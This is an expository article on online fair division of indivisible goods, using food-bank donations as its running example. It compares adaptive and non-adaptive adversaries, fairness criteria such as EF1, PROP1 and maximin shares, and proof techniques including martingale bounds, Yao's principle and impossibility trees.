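# Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Adversaries in Online Fair Allocation

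## What is being allocated, what counts as fair, and what does each adversary see?

Online fair allocation, or online fair division, is the problem of sharing indivisible goods fairly among a fixed group of recipients when the goods arrive one at a time. The allocator must give each good to one recipient as it arrives, without knowing what will arrive next, and cannot take it back. Many results in the field are worst-case guarantees, which state that an allocation rule will achieve at least a certain level of fairness on any sequence of goods. To prove such a guarantee, researchers imagine an adversary who picks the goods to make the outcome as unfair as possible.

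How fair the outcome can be depends heavily on whether the adversary sees who received the earlier goods before choosing the later ones. An adaptive adversary does, while a non-adaptive adversary has to choose the whole sequence at the start. In *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025) put the best achievable envy (roughly, how much one recipient prefers another's pile to her own) after T goods at about √T against an adaptive adversary and about √(log T) against a non-adaptive one. For a million goods, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and a little under 4.

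### The food bank

The model grew out of work with Food Bank Australia, where demand was rising by more than 10% a year. Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues had already built an app to help collect and deliver donated food, and in *Online Fair Division* (2015) they turned to the question of which charity should get which donation. Donors bring food in throughout the day, and the food bank has to start distributing it before anyone knows what else will come. *Expected Outcomes and Manipulations in Online Fair Division* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2017) explains that waiting until evening to divide the day's donations all at once would be too late. Toby Walsh had proposed the abstract problem in 2014, and the 2015 paper analysed two simple rules for it.

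Similar decisions come up elsewhere in food rescue. Indiana's Food Drop programme redirects rejected truckloads of food to food banks, and Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) report in *Automating Food Drop* that an employee was choosing each truckload's destination by hand. Without a deliberate rule, the result can be very lopsided. Benadè (2023) describes three years of data from several Florida counties, where recipients had to respond to notifications about available food. The better-staffed recipients responded faster, and 5% of recipients took 50% of the donations.

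In the model there are n agents (the charities) and T goods (the donations). When a good g arrives, the algorithm learns each agent i's value for it, a non-negative number v_i(g), and must then assign all of g to one agent permanently. The goods agent i holds form her bundle, A_i, and her value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. This is a simplification, since a pantry with one fridge may have little use for a fifth crate of milk, but nearly all the theory relies on it. The algorithm knows n from the start but usually does not know T. In the 2015 paper the charities themselves declared which items they liked, so the paper also examines whether a charity could gain by lying. Later work on adversaries mostly assumes the values are true.

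### Envy and shares, with numbers

Suppose two pantries, run by Ana and Bea, and four donations:

| | Rice | Milk | Beans | Fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Bea's value | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Say the algorithm gives the fruit to Ana and the other three goods to Bea. By her own values Ana holds 0.2, while Bea's bundle would be worth 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8 to her. Her envy is the difference, 1.6. Bea values her own bundle at 2.0 and Ana's at 0.4, so she envies nobody. The envy of an allocation is the largest such figure over all pairs of agents,

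Envy(A) = max over i and j of max{0, v_i(A_j) − v_i(A_i)},

which here is 1.6. Each comparison uses only the envious agent's own values. Taking the maximum across agents does need a common scale, however, and for that reason the work on envy restricts the value of any single good to the range from 0 to 1.

Zero envy is not always possible. If two agents both want the only good, one of them will go without. The usual relaxation is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which requires that, for any pair of agents, removing some single good from the envied bundle eliminates the envy. Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) is stricter and requires this whichever good is removed. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (Goldberg, Robinson and Teh, 2026) describes the difference in terms of the envious agent's values. For EF1 it is enough to remove the good she values most, while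 EFX must hold even after removing the one she values least. Ana's case fails even EF1, because without the rice she still values Bea's bundle at 0.9 and her own at 0.2. EFk allows up to k removals, and an α in front of any of these names means that an agent's own bundle need only be worth a fraction α of what remains of the other's. Ana's bundle is worth 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, of what remains of Bea's after the best removal, so the allocation is 0.22-EF1.

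The allocation would have been EFX if the algorithm had given Ana the rice and Bea the rest. Ana would value her own bundle at 0.9 and Bea's at 1.1, so her envy would be 0.2. Removing even the fruit, the item she values least in Bea's bundle, would eliminate it.

Proportionality leaves the other bundles out of it. An agent's proportional share is one n-th of her total value for all goods, so 1.0 for Ana and 1.2 for Bea. Since a single good again makes exact proportionality impossible, the standard relaxation is proportionality up to one good (PROP1), under which each agent must reach her share after adding one good from outside her bundle. With a fraction α, the condition for every agent i reads

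v_i(A_i) + (her highest value for a good outside A_i) ≥ α · v_i(all goods)/n.

In the first allocation, Ana has 0.2 from the fruit. The rice, which Bea keeps, would add 0.9 and bring Ana's total to 1.1, above her share of 1.0. Bea is already above her own share, so the allocation is PROP1, even though Ana holds only a tenth of what the donations are worth to her.

PROP1 is lenient with four goods but gets harder to satisfy as goods accumulate. If twenty identical crates, each worth 1 to both pantries, all go to Bea, Ana's proportional share is 10, but her empty bundle plus one crate is worth 1, so the allocation is only 0.1-PROP1. With two thousand crates, the factor drops to 0.001. PROPk lets her add k goods instead of one, but for any fixed k the factor still eventually shrinks as crates accumulate.

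The last criterion is the maximin share (MMS), the value an agent could secure by dividing all the goods into n bundles herself and receiving the worst one. Ana's best division puts the rice in one bundle (0.9) and everything else in the other (1.1), so her maximin share is 0.9. The rice alone meets that share exactly, but the fruit alone falls far short of it. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness of the Envy-Cycle-Elimination Algorithm* (2024) notes that an agent's maximin share never exceeds her proportional share. This is because the worst of n bundles cannot be worth more than their average.

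*Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* (Choo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that EF1 and MMS each imply PROP1. To prove this for EF1, let b be agent i's highest value for a good outside her bundle. Under EF1 she values every other bundle at no more than v_i(A_i) + b. Her total value for all n bundles is therefore at most n · v_i(A_i) + (n − 1) · b, and dividing by n shows that v_i(A_i) + b is at least her proportional share. Since PROP1 is the easiest of the three to guarantee, any adversary who can prevent it can also prevent EF1 and MMS.

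EF1 is easy to guarantee when all the goods are available at once. Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* that agents can take turns picking their favourite remaining good, and the result is always EF1. An online algorithm cannot run this procedure because most of the goods have not arrived yet.

### Fair on average and fair in the outcome

A randomized online algorithm can be fair in two senses. An ex-ante guarantee concerns expected values before any random choices are made, while a realized guarantee concerns the allocation the agents receive.

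A lottery can be fair ex ante even when every outcome is as unfair as possible. Suppose a coin flip decides which pantry gets all four donations. Ana's expected value is half of 2.0, which is her proportional share, and she values Bea's bundle equally in expectation, so she has no envy ex ante. The same holds for Bea. But whichever way the coin lands, one pantry gets everything and the other gets nothing, leaving the loser with envy of 2.0 or 2.4. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) uses this lottery to show how little ex-ante fairness requires. A lottery can also keep each outcome close to even. For two agents and eleven identical goods, *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (2026) suggests randomizing only who gets six goods and who gets five, which is still proportional in expectation.

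Most randomized rules for online allocation fall between these extremes. Uniform random allocation gives each good to an agent drawn uniformly and independently, whatever the values. The Like rule, one of the two rules in the 2015 food-bank paper, draws only among the agents who value the good positively. Aleksandrov and colleagues proved that Like is envy-free ex ante, but they also saw that an agent can want every item and lose every draw. If Ana and Bea both want all ten donations, one of them will end up with nothing about once in 500 runs.

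Requiring fairness for every outcome of the coin flips would make randomness useless, because an algorithm that met this requirement would still meet it if its designer fixed all the flips in advance. Researchers instead accept a small failure probability δ. A high-probability guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all agents reach the required level in the same allocation. The other common form is a guarantee in expectation. In *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026) measure each agent's bundle against that agent's share, take the worst-off agent in each outcome, and then average over outcomes. The all-or-nothing lottery scores 0 on this measure because the worst-off pantry always receives nothing. Averaging first and then finding the worst-off agent would give the lottery a perfect score.

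### Who commits to what, and when

Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations*, describe the choice of goods as a game between adversary and algorithm. In both versions that matter here the designer moves first, by committing to an algorithm, and the adversary gets to read it, including the probabilities it uses. After that the two versions differ:

| | Non-adaptive adversary | Adaptive adversary |
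|---|---|---|
| Before the first good | Writes down every good and every agent's value for it | Commits to nothing |
| When good t is due | Has no move left | Chooses the values for good t, knowing who received goods 1 to t − 1 |
| After the algorithm assigns good t | Has no move left | Sees the recipient and prepares good t + 1 |

Many papers call non-adaptive adversaries "oblivious". Neither type of adversary knows the result of a random draw in advance. For example, the adaptive adversary sets the values of the fifth good before the draw that decides who receives it.

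An adaptive adversary is at least as strong as a non-adaptive one, since it can ignore the history and present a list of goods fixed in advance. Against a non-adaptive adversary, a guarantee with probability 1 − δ must hold for every fixed list of goods, and the only randomness is in the algorithm's choices. Against an adaptive adversary, it must hold for every strategy, meaning every rule for choosing the next good based on the history so far. The list of goods is then also random, because it depends on the algorithm's earlier random choices.

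If T is not known in advance, an adaptive adversary can also end the sequence when the allocation looks worst. Even if T is fixed beforehand, the adversary can achieve much the same effect by making the remaining goods worthless to everyone, as Benadè and colleagues observe.

Papers describe the adaptive adversary in slightly different words. Choo and colleagues let it observe the algorithm's past decisions and "internal randomness", and the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) likewise lets it see the algorithm's random bits. Neoh and Teh's *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (2026) specifies more exactly that the adversary sees the earlier goods and who received them, but not future random choices. These descriptions are nearly equivalent for an algorithm that flips fresh coins for each good, as uniform random allocation does. They can differ for an algorithm that draws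 a secret number at the start and uses it throughout, because an adversary who saw that number could work out later decisions too. From here on, "adaptive" has Neoh and Teh's meaning. An impossibility result under this meaning also holds under the other, where the adversary sees more.

In the older literature on online algorithms, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) distinguished oblivious, adaptive online and adaptive offline adversaries and proved theorems relating their strength in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*. In their setting, an algorithm serves a stream of requests at some cost, and the adversary must serve the same requests for comparison. Both adaptive adversaries see the same information, but the online one must serve each request as it arrives, while the offline one incurs only the cost of the best solution in hindsight, as Albers (2003) explains in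 her survey *Online algorithms*. Envy and PROP1 compare bundles within a single allocation and assign the adversary no cost, so the distinction between the two adaptive types does not apply and one adaptive adversary is enough.

### Why the distinction needs coins

A deterministic algorithm always makes the same choice after the same history, so the two adversaries are equally dangerous to it. Suppose the rule is to give each good to whoever has fewer goods so far, and to Ana if there is a tie. An adaptive adversary who wants to hurt Ana could send a good that both pantries value at 0.1 whenever Ana is next, and one that both value at 1 whenever Bea is. After ten goods, Ana's are worth 0.5 and Bea's are worth 5, so Ana's envy is 4.5.

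The adversary didn't need to watch the allocation, though. The rule gives the first good to Ana, the second to Bea, the third to Ana and so on, so the adversary can write down 0.1, 1, 0.1, 1 and the rest in advance. It can do the same for any deterministic rule by simulating the algorithm, noting which good its adaptive strategy would send at each step, and submitting the finished list. Ben-David and colleagues made this point for online algorithms in general. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, in fair division, whatever an adaptive adversary can do to every algorithm, a non-adaptive one can do to every deterministic algorithm. The equivalence also means that a deterministic rule that is fair on every fixed list is fair against an adaptive adversary.

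If a coin flip settles ties, the list 0.1, 1, 0.1, 1 no longer singles out Ana, because either pantry may get the poor good in each pair. An adversary that can watch the allocations can still target her. It sees who gets the first good of a pair, infers from the rule who must get the second, and makes the second good valuable only when it is going to Bea.

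## Why does seeing past choices help the adversary, and when does it not?

Suppose the food bank uses uniform random allocation, flipping a fair coin to decide whether Ana or Bea gets each good. The goods come in blocks of ten. All goods in a block have the same value to both pantries, and each is worth a million times as much as a good in the previous block.

An adaptive adversary who wants to hurt Ana looks at the result of each block and keeps sending blocks until Bea wins all ten coin flips in one. This happens in a given block with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, so the adversary needs 1,024 blocks on average and eventually succeeds with probability 1. The last block accounts for almost all the value. If each good in that block is worth 1 to Ana, her total value for all goods is about 10, her proportional share is about 5, and her own bundle is worth almost nothing. Adding one good from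 Bea's bundle raises the value of Ana's bundle to about 1, so the allocation is only about 0.2-PROP1.

A non-adaptive adversary must fix the number of blocks in advance. Whatever number it picks, only the last block matters, and Ana misses all of it in one run out of 1,024. The coins are equally fair against an adaptive adversary, but it can keep adding blocks until Ana misses a whole one, and then stop. With blocks of 100 goods, it could push Ana down to 0.02, although it would have to wait about 10³⁰ blocks. On a fixed list of such blocks, the probability of this happening to her is less than one in 10³⁰.

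The adversary needs only a limited number of goods with bounded values. If T is fixed at 50,000, there are 5,000 blocks, and the probability that at least one goes entirely to Bea is more than 99%. After the first such block, the adversary sends only worthless goods. It can also scale the values so that a good in the 5,000th block is worth 1 and earlier goods are worth less.

With T fixed, Ana still values her own bundle and Bea's equally in expectation, because every coin flip is fair no matter how much the adversary has put at stake. The adversary is like a gambler who raises the stakes until he wins, which makes him very likely to win but doesn't improve his average.

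Sending increasingly valuable blocks of goods works because PROP1 is a ratio, so a valuable enough block makes everything before it irrelevant. Envy, however, is a difference measured on a fixed scale, so an adversary's early success with tiny values adds almost nothing to it. Benade and colleagues proved that an adversary who wants to maximize expected envy under uniform random allocation can do no better than send goods that everyone values at 1, which doesn't require seeing past choices.

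### Why coin flips gain nothing against an adaptive adversary

A food bank that alternated between the pantries would give each one five goods from every block, and the strategy above would fail completely. So here a deterministic rule beats a random one. More generally, for any realized measure of fairness, some deterministic algorithm does at least as well against adaptive adversaries as the best randomized one.

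An adversary that sees past choices can force envy of 1.25 with three goods. The first is worth 0.75 to both pantries, Ana and Bea. If Ana receives it, the adversary sends a second good worth 1 to Ana and 0.5 to Bea. If Ana gets this one too, Bea has nothing and envies Ana by 1.25, and the adversary makes the third good worthless. If Bea gets it, each pantry envies the other by 0.25, and a third good worth 1 to both raises the envy of whichever pantry misses it to 1.25. If Bea receives the first good instead, the adversary swaps the two values of the second. Choosing recipients at random doesn't help, because every possible sequence of recipients leads to the same envy.

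An adversary that writes its list in advance has to choose one version of the second good. Suppose it chooses the one worth 1 to Ana and 0.5 to Bea, followed by a good worth 1 to both. An algorithm can flip a coin for the first good and give the second to the pantry that loses. If Ana wins the flip, the final envy is 1.25, as before. If Bea wins, each pantry prefers its own bundle by 0.25 after two goods, and the third good leaves envy of 0.75, so the final envy averages 1 over the two outcomes.

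The general argument is backward induction. Fix T, and let the adversary choose each good from a finite menu of possible values. A position is the full record of goods and recipients so far, and W is the envy that will result from a position if both sides play as well as they can. After the last good, W is the envy of the finished allocation. For earlier positions,

W(position, new good) = min over recipients i of W(position after i gets the good),

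W(position) = max over goods on the menu of W(position, good).

If a deterministic algorithm always picks a minimizing recipient, the final envy is at most W(start). If the adversary always picks a maximizing good, the final envy is at least W(start), whoever receives the goods. A randomized algorithm therefore can't get expected envy below W(start) against this adversary, because its expected envy is an average of outcomes that are all at least W(start).

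This proves that a good deterministic algorithm exists but gives no practical way to run it. With two agents and 50 goods, a single list of goods already has about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of recipients.

The argument gives a stronger result for high-probability guarantees. If a finished allocation scores 1 when it misses a target such as 0.5-PROP1 and 0 when it meets it, W(start) is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, some deterministic algorithm always meets the target. If it is 1, the adversary can make every algorithm miss it with certainty. So if any algorithm guarantees even a 1% chance of success against every adaptive adversary, there is a deterministic algorithm that never fails. In the impossibility result that Neoh and Teh proved for PROP1, the violation likewise occurs in every run.

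Two of the assumptions are easy to relax:

- **Infinitely many possible values.** If a good can have any value from 0 to 1, there may be no single worst good, and the adversary may only be able to get arbitrarily close to W. The algorithm still chooses among n recipients, so its minimum always exists and a deterministic algorithm is still optimal.
- **An unknown number of goods.** There is now no last good to work back from. Zeng and Psomas (2019), in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division*, avoid the problem by fixing T before the adversary chooses a strategy. Otherwise, call a position lost if the adversary can force a violation from it within some bounded number of further goods. If a position is not lost, then for every next good there is a recipient who keeps it that way. (If all n choices led to lost positions, the largest of their n bounds, plus one, would be a bound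 for the current position, which would then be lost too.) A deterministic algorithm can always choose such a recipient.

The finite number of recipients also explains why knowing T often doesn't help the algorithm. Suppose an adversary's strategy reaches a violation after finitely many goods along every possible sequence of recipients. Neoh and Teh apply König's lemma, by which a tree with finitely many branches at each node and no infinite path must be finite, so some number M bounds the length of every sequence. The adversary can announce M at the start and fill any remaining places with worthless goods. Because the tree contains only finitely many values, the adversary can also scale them all to between 0 and 1 without changing any PROP1 comparison. The block strategy, which defeats uniform random allocation but not every algorithm, doesn't reach a violation along every sequence, because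 Ana could in principle win a flip in every block forever.

Coins do help in two situations, even against an adaptive adversary. One is when the guarantee is ex ante. If there is only one good and both pantries want it, a coin flip removes all envy in expectation, which no deterministic choice can do. Backward induction doesn't apply because ex-ante envy compares averages over many outcomes, so a single finished allocation has no score of its own.

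The other case is when the algorithm has no memory. A deterministic rule that looks only at the current good must give identical goods to the same agent every time, so T goods worth 1 to everyone produce envy of T. Uniform random allocation also has no memory, but its envy grows only roughly as √T. The deterministic algorithm in the argument above needs the whole history.

### The theorems behind the three classical adversaries

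These ideas come from the general theory of online algorithms. Ben-David and colleagues studied "request-answer games", in which an adversary makes requests, an algorithm answers each one from a finite set, and the requests and answers determine a cost. An algorithm is c-competitive if its expected cost is at most c times the lowest possible cost of serving the same requests, plus a constant.

One of their examples is paging. A computer keeps K pages of data in fast memory, and a request for any other page counts as one fault and forces the algorithm to evict a page. No deterministic algorithm can be better than K-competitive. A randomized one achieves a competitive ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K against an oblivious adversary, which is about 5.2 when K is 100.

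Against an adaptive online adversary, the comparison is instead with the cost of the adversary's own answers, each given before it sees the algorithm's. Ben-David and colleagues proved two main theorems:

1. If a randomized algorithm is c-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary, then there is a deterministic c-competitive algorithm.
2. If an algorithm G is c-competitive against every adaptive online adversary, and some algorithm H is d-competitive against every oblivious adversary, then G is cd-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary.

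The proof of the first result is the argument about lost positions, where a violation now means that the algorithm's cost exceeds c times the hindsight optimum. The requests and the algorithm's answers determine both the cost and the optimum, so the record shows whether a violation has occurred. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) gives this result as the reason researchers do not consider randomization against this adversary in the ordinary sequential setting.

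For the second theorem, suppose an adaptive offline adversary chooses requests by watching G. Suppose it also passes each request to a private copy of H and is charged H's cost instead of the hindsight optimum. Since H answers immediately, this is an adaptive online adversary, so G's expected cost is at most c times H's. The requests depend on G's coin flips but not on H's, so H can treat them as fixed in advance. H's expected cost is therefore at most d times the optimum, which makes G's at most cd times the optimum.

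Together the theorems imply that a deterministic cd-competitive algorithm exists. They also limit how much randomness can help against an adaptive online adversary. An algorithm that is c-competitive against that adversary is also c-competitive against an oblivious one, so some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most c².

A small game, adapted from one in the same paper, shows how much the three adversaries can differ. The game has a large number of options, arranged in pairs. The algorithm picks one option at random, and the adversary then requests an option. The cost is 1 if the adversary requests the option the algorithm picked, 50 if it requests that option's partner, and 5 if it requests any other option.

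| Adversary | What it can do | Algorithm's cost | Adversary's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Names its request in advance | Almost always 5 | 1 | About 5 |
| Adaptive online | Sees the algorithm's pick and requests its partner, but has already made its own pick | Almost always 50 | Almost always 5 | About 10 |
| Adaptive offline | Requests the partner, then makes its own pick in hindsight | 50 | 1 | 50 |

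A deterministic algorithm would have a ratio of 50 against all three adversaries, so randomness helps against the adaptive online adversary. Backward induction fails against this adversary because the result depends on the adversary's own pick, which the algorithm cannot see.

Fair division has no such hidden choice, even when the measure of fairness involves a hindsight calculation. The goods alone determine each agent's maximin share and the lowest possible envy, so the reasoning behind the first theorem still applies if researchers compare the algorithm's allocation with either benchmark.

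### Guarantees for every possible outcome

Seeing past choices also doesn't help the adversary when δ = 0, meaning that every allocation the algorithm might produce must be fair. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) proves that if a randomized algorithm can guarantee this on every fixed list of goods, then a deterministic algorithm can guarantee the same level of fairness.

The proof constructs a deterministic algorithm from the randomized one. The deterministic algorithm fixes a numbering of the agents. When a good arrives, it gives the good to the lowest-numbered agent who would receive it with positive probability under the randomized algorithm, given the goods so far and the recipients already chosen. Each choice has positive probability given the earlier ones, so the whole sequence does too. The randomized algorithm could therefore have produced the same allocation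 on the same list of goods, and by assumption every allocation it can produce is fair.

The new algorithm is deterministic and fair on every fixed list, so it is also fair against an adaptive adversary. Under this standard, algorithms can achieve the same levels of fairness against either adversary. When applied to uniform random allocation, the construction gives every good to agent 1. Uniform random allocation can produce this outcome, so it guarantees little fairness when the guarantee must hold for every outcome.

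Neoh, Peters and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, had proved a similar result for adaptive adversaries by fixing all the coin flips in advance. That argument doesn't quite prove Chen and Long's version, which only requires the randomized algorithm to succeed with probability one on each list. Suppose an algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and fails only if Ana's value for the first good equals that number. On any given list, it fails with probability zero. But if the designer fixes the number in advance, the algorithm fails on any list where Ana's first value is that number. Chen and Long's construction avoids this problem by following only choices that have positive probability.

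The equivalence no longer holds once the designer accepts some risk. An impossibility result can rule out a guarantee of fairness in every outcome even if the unfair outcomes are extremely rare. If 100 identical goods arrive under uniform random allocation, the chance that one of the two pantries gets them all is 2⁻⁹⁹. Chen and Long therefore needed separate arguments to bound the probability of success for EF1 and EFX.

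### Goods that can be split

If the food bank could divide donations, it could split each one equally among all n agents. Every agent would then value all the bundles equally and receive exactly her proportional share, whatever goods the adversary chose and whether or not it saw past allocations. The food bank could also split each good equally among only the agents who want it. This is still envy-free, and everyone gets at least her proportional share because no good is divided more than n ways. Cohen and colleagues use this second division as a benchmark for algorithms that must allocate goods whole.

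More generally, splitting goods can replace coin flips in any algorithm. Suppose a randomized algorithm would give the current good to Ana with probability 0.7, averaged over all its coin flips so far. The deterministic version gives her 70% of the good. These percentages depend only on the goods that have already arrived, so the algorithm can calculate them before it allocates the current good. Since values add up, each agent's value for any bundle equals its expected value under the randomized algorithm.

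The maximum envy on any fixed list is then no higher than the randomized algorithm's expected maximum envy, and it may be much lower. Suppose Ana envies Bea by 2 in half the outcomes and values Bea's bundle at 2 less than her own in the other half. Her expected envy is 1, but after splitting it is 0 because the two differences cancel. The same averaging never worsens the worst-off agent's position relative to her proportional share. Because the new algorithm makes no random choices, an adaptive adversary can do no more harm to it than a fixed list can.

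Because the food bank must give out whole crates, it can split them 50–50 only on average. Each coin flip puts one pantry a full crate ahead, and an adaptive adversary knows which one before it chooses the next crate.

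## Which proof methods work under each adversary?

To prove that a randomized algorithm is fair, researchers usually have to bound a sum of random terms, one for each good. In the simplest case, the two pantries agree on every value and a fair coin decides who gets each good. Let good t be worth v_t, between 0 and 1, and let s_t be +1 if Bea gets it and −1 if Ana does. After T goods, the sum

D = s_1·v_1 + s_2·v_2 + … + s_T·v_T

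is Ana's envy if it is positive, and Bea's envy is −D if it is negative. The adversary wants D to be far from zero.

### Sums of coin flips

On a fixed list, the values are constants and the signs are independent. The standard method is to pick a number λ > 0 and study e^(λD), which is very large whenever D is large. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches c with probability at most m/c, so

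P(D ≥ a) ≤ E[e^(λD)] / e^(λa).

Since e^(λD) is a product of T independent factors, its mean is the product of their means. Each factor has mean (e^(λv_t) + e^(−λv_t))/2, which is at most e^(λ²/2). Setting λ = a/T gives

P(D ≥ a) ≤ e^(−a²/(2T)).

With 10,000 goods, the probability that either pantry's envy reaches 400 is at most 2e^(−8), or less than one in a thousand.

Chernoff and Bernstein bounds come from the same calculation. One version of Chernoff's bound applies to independent terms between 0 and 1 whose sum has mean μ. The probability that the sum is (1 − ε)μ or less is then at most e^(−ε²μ/2). For example, if 1,000 crates worth 1 each go to ten pantries uniformly at random, each pantry gets 100 on average, and the chance that a given pantry gets 50 or fewer is below four in a million.

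Bernstein's bound also uses the variance. If independent terms have mean zero, none exceeds 1, and their variances add up to V, then the sum reaches a with probability at most e^(−a²/(2(V + a/3))). This is much stronger than the bound with T when most terms are small. If the 10,000 goods are worth only 0.1 each, V is 100, and Bernstein's bound on the probability that D reaches 60 is e^(−15), compared with 0.84 from the bound with T.

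Against an adaptive adversary, v_5 can depend on the first four coin flips, so the terms are no longer independent and the mean of the product no longer splits into a product of means. But the fifth coin is still fair whatever value the adversary chooses. This makes D a martingale, a running total whose next change averages zero given everything so far.

That is enough to repeat the calculation one good at a time. Let D_t be the sum after t goods, and let

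M_t = e^(λD_t − λ²t/2).

Once the adversary has chosen v_t, the average of M_t over the coin flip is at most M_(t−1). The mean of M_T is therefore at most M_0 = 1, which gives the same bound, e^(−a²/(2T)). The probability that envy reaches 400 after 10,000 goods is still less than one in a thousand.

A special case of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the total of T random changes. If each change t has mean zero given the past and size at most c_t, then for any a > 0 the total reaches a with probability at most e^(−a²/(2(c_1² + … + c_T²))).

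The limits c_t must be fixed in advance. On a fixed list, the variance V = v_1² + … + v_T² is a known number and can replace T in the bound on D. An adaptive adversary can influence V by choosing values in response to earlier allocations. In the block strategy described earlier, the adversary stops once Bea wins a whole block of ten goods. That block outweighs everything before it, so if each of its goods counts as 1, D and V are both about 10. Treating V as a constant would give this outcome a probability of at most e^(−5), or 0.7%, but the adversary achieves it almost every time.

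Freedman's inequality, the martingale version of Bernstein's bound, avoids this mistake by treating the total and the variance together. Suppose no change exceeds 1, and let V_t be the sum of the variances of the first t changes, each calculated given the past. For any a and b fixed in advance,

P(at some time t, the total is at least a and V_t is at most b) ≤ e^(−a²/(2(b + a/3))).

A proof that must cover every possible variance can apply the inequality with b = 1, 2, 4, 8, ... and add up the failure probabilities. For envy, the variance V is at most the number of goods T, so 15 values of b are enough for 10,000 goods. PROP1 has no fixed scale, so the proof can need an unlimited number of values of b, and the failure probabilities can add up to more than 1.

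### The step that needs a fixed list

A proof for fixed lists may fail against an adaptive adversary if it assumes that the next good is independent of the algorithm's current state. The proof for D used this assumption to split the mean of a product into a product of means, and a martingale argument could replace that step. In other proofs, the step that relies on independence cannot be replaced.

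Cohen and colleagues prove that, on any fixed list, the Like rule is very likely to be close to EFk for a large enough k. To compare Ana with Bea, they go through the goods Ana wants, from most to least valuable to her, and count how many each pantry has received so far. Each of these goods is at least as likely to go to Ana as to Bea. They use an exponential similar to M_t to show that the probability of Bea's count ever exceeding N/(1 − ε) + k, where N is Ana's count at the same point, is at most e^(−εk/2). If Bea's count never exceeds that bound, Ana values her own bundle at no less than 1 − ε times the value she places on Bea's bundle without its k best goods, as ranked by Ana.

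The exponential step of the proof would still work against an adaptive adversary, because the draw for each arriving good is still fair, but the ranking step would fail. On a fixed list, the draws are independent, so the proof can go through them in any order. In the block strategy, the top ten goods in Ana's ranking are the last block, which is last because Bea won all ten. Given the ranking, those ten draws are no longer fair. A cleverer proof wouldn't help, because Neoh and Teh's impossibility result also rules out every positive approximation to EFk, for any fixed k.

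The self-balancing walk, an algorithm for splitting vectors evenly, has a similar weak point, because its analysis treats the next vector as fixed while the current imbalance is random. If noise blurs the adversary's choices, a coupling argument can sometimes restore enough independence. Proofs based on pessimistic estimators work against both adversaries because they don't need the next good to be independent of the algorithm's past random choices. A pessimistic estimator is a potential function that a deterministic algorithm can keep from growing, whatever good comes next.

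### Yao's principle

Impossibility results need different tools. Against a non-adaptive adversary, the usual one is Yao's principle, which replaces the algorithm's randomness with randomness in the list:

*If every deterministic algorithm has expected envy of at least c on a random list, then every randomized algorithm has expected envy of at least c on some fixed list.*

To prove it, suppose the randomized algorithm flips all its coins at the start. It is then a random choice among deterministic algorithms. Each of these has average envy of at least c over the random list, so the average over both the coins and the list is also at least c. Averaging over the coins first gives the randomized algorithm's expected envy on each list. The average of these expected values over the lists is still at least c, so the expected envy on at least one list is at least c.

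As *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (2015) points out, this direction of the principle needs only a change in the order of summation, not game theory. The argument also works for failure probabilities and, with a small adjustment, for competitive ratios. For example, *Online Span Minimization for Flexible Uniform Jobs* (2026) divides the algorithm's average cost by the average optimal cost in a scheduling proof. In every version, the list must be drawn independently of the algorithm's coins so that a single list can be held fixed while averaging over the coins.

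The three-good game from earlier, in which an adaptive adversary forces envy of 1.25, makes a small example. The first good is again worth 0.75 to both pantries. One coin flip now decides which pantry values the second good at 1 and which at 0.5, and another decides whether the third is worth 1 to both or nothing to either. Suppose a deterministic algorithm gives the first good to Ana and makes the best choice for the third. It then has these options for the second:

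| Who values the second good at 1 | Who gets it | Envy if the third good is worth 1 | Envy if the third good is worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | Bea | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Bea | Ana | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Ana | Bea | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ana | Ana | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Its lowest possible envy is 0.375 in one case and 0.75 in the other, for an average of 0.5625. Giving the first good to Bea leads to the same numbers with the names swapped. By Yao's principle, every randomized algorithm therefore has expected envy of at least 0.5625 on one of the four lists.

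These four lists cannot prove a lower bound above 0.5625, because one algorithm has expected envy of exactly 0.5625 on each of them. It flips a coin for the first good. If the loser values the second good at 1, the loser gets it. Otherwise the winner gets it with probability 7/8. For any finite collection of lists, the minimax theorem guarantees that some algorithm matches the lower bound given by the adversary's best distribution over them. Finding that distribution is usually the hard part.

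### Trees with a violation on every branch

An impossibility proof for an adaptive adversary need not use probability. It can describe a tree, as Neoh and Teh's proof does, in which each node is a good, each branch from it is a possible recipient, and every path ends in an unfair allocation.

Zhou, Bai and Wu (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Scheduling*, build a tree of this kind for maximin shares with three agents. The algorithm knows in advance that each agent's values add up to 3. The first good is worth a tiny amount ε to everyone, and agent 1 is whoever receives it. The second is worth r²ε to agent 1, for some large number r, and ε to the other two.

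If agent 1 also gets the second good, the adversary sends one last good containing all the remaining value. Agents 2 and 3 have nothing, and only one of them can receive it, so the other ends up with a bundle worth 0 although her maximin share is positive. The algorithm therefore has to give the second good to someone else, say agent 2. The adversary then sends a third good, worth rε, r²ε and ε to agents 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

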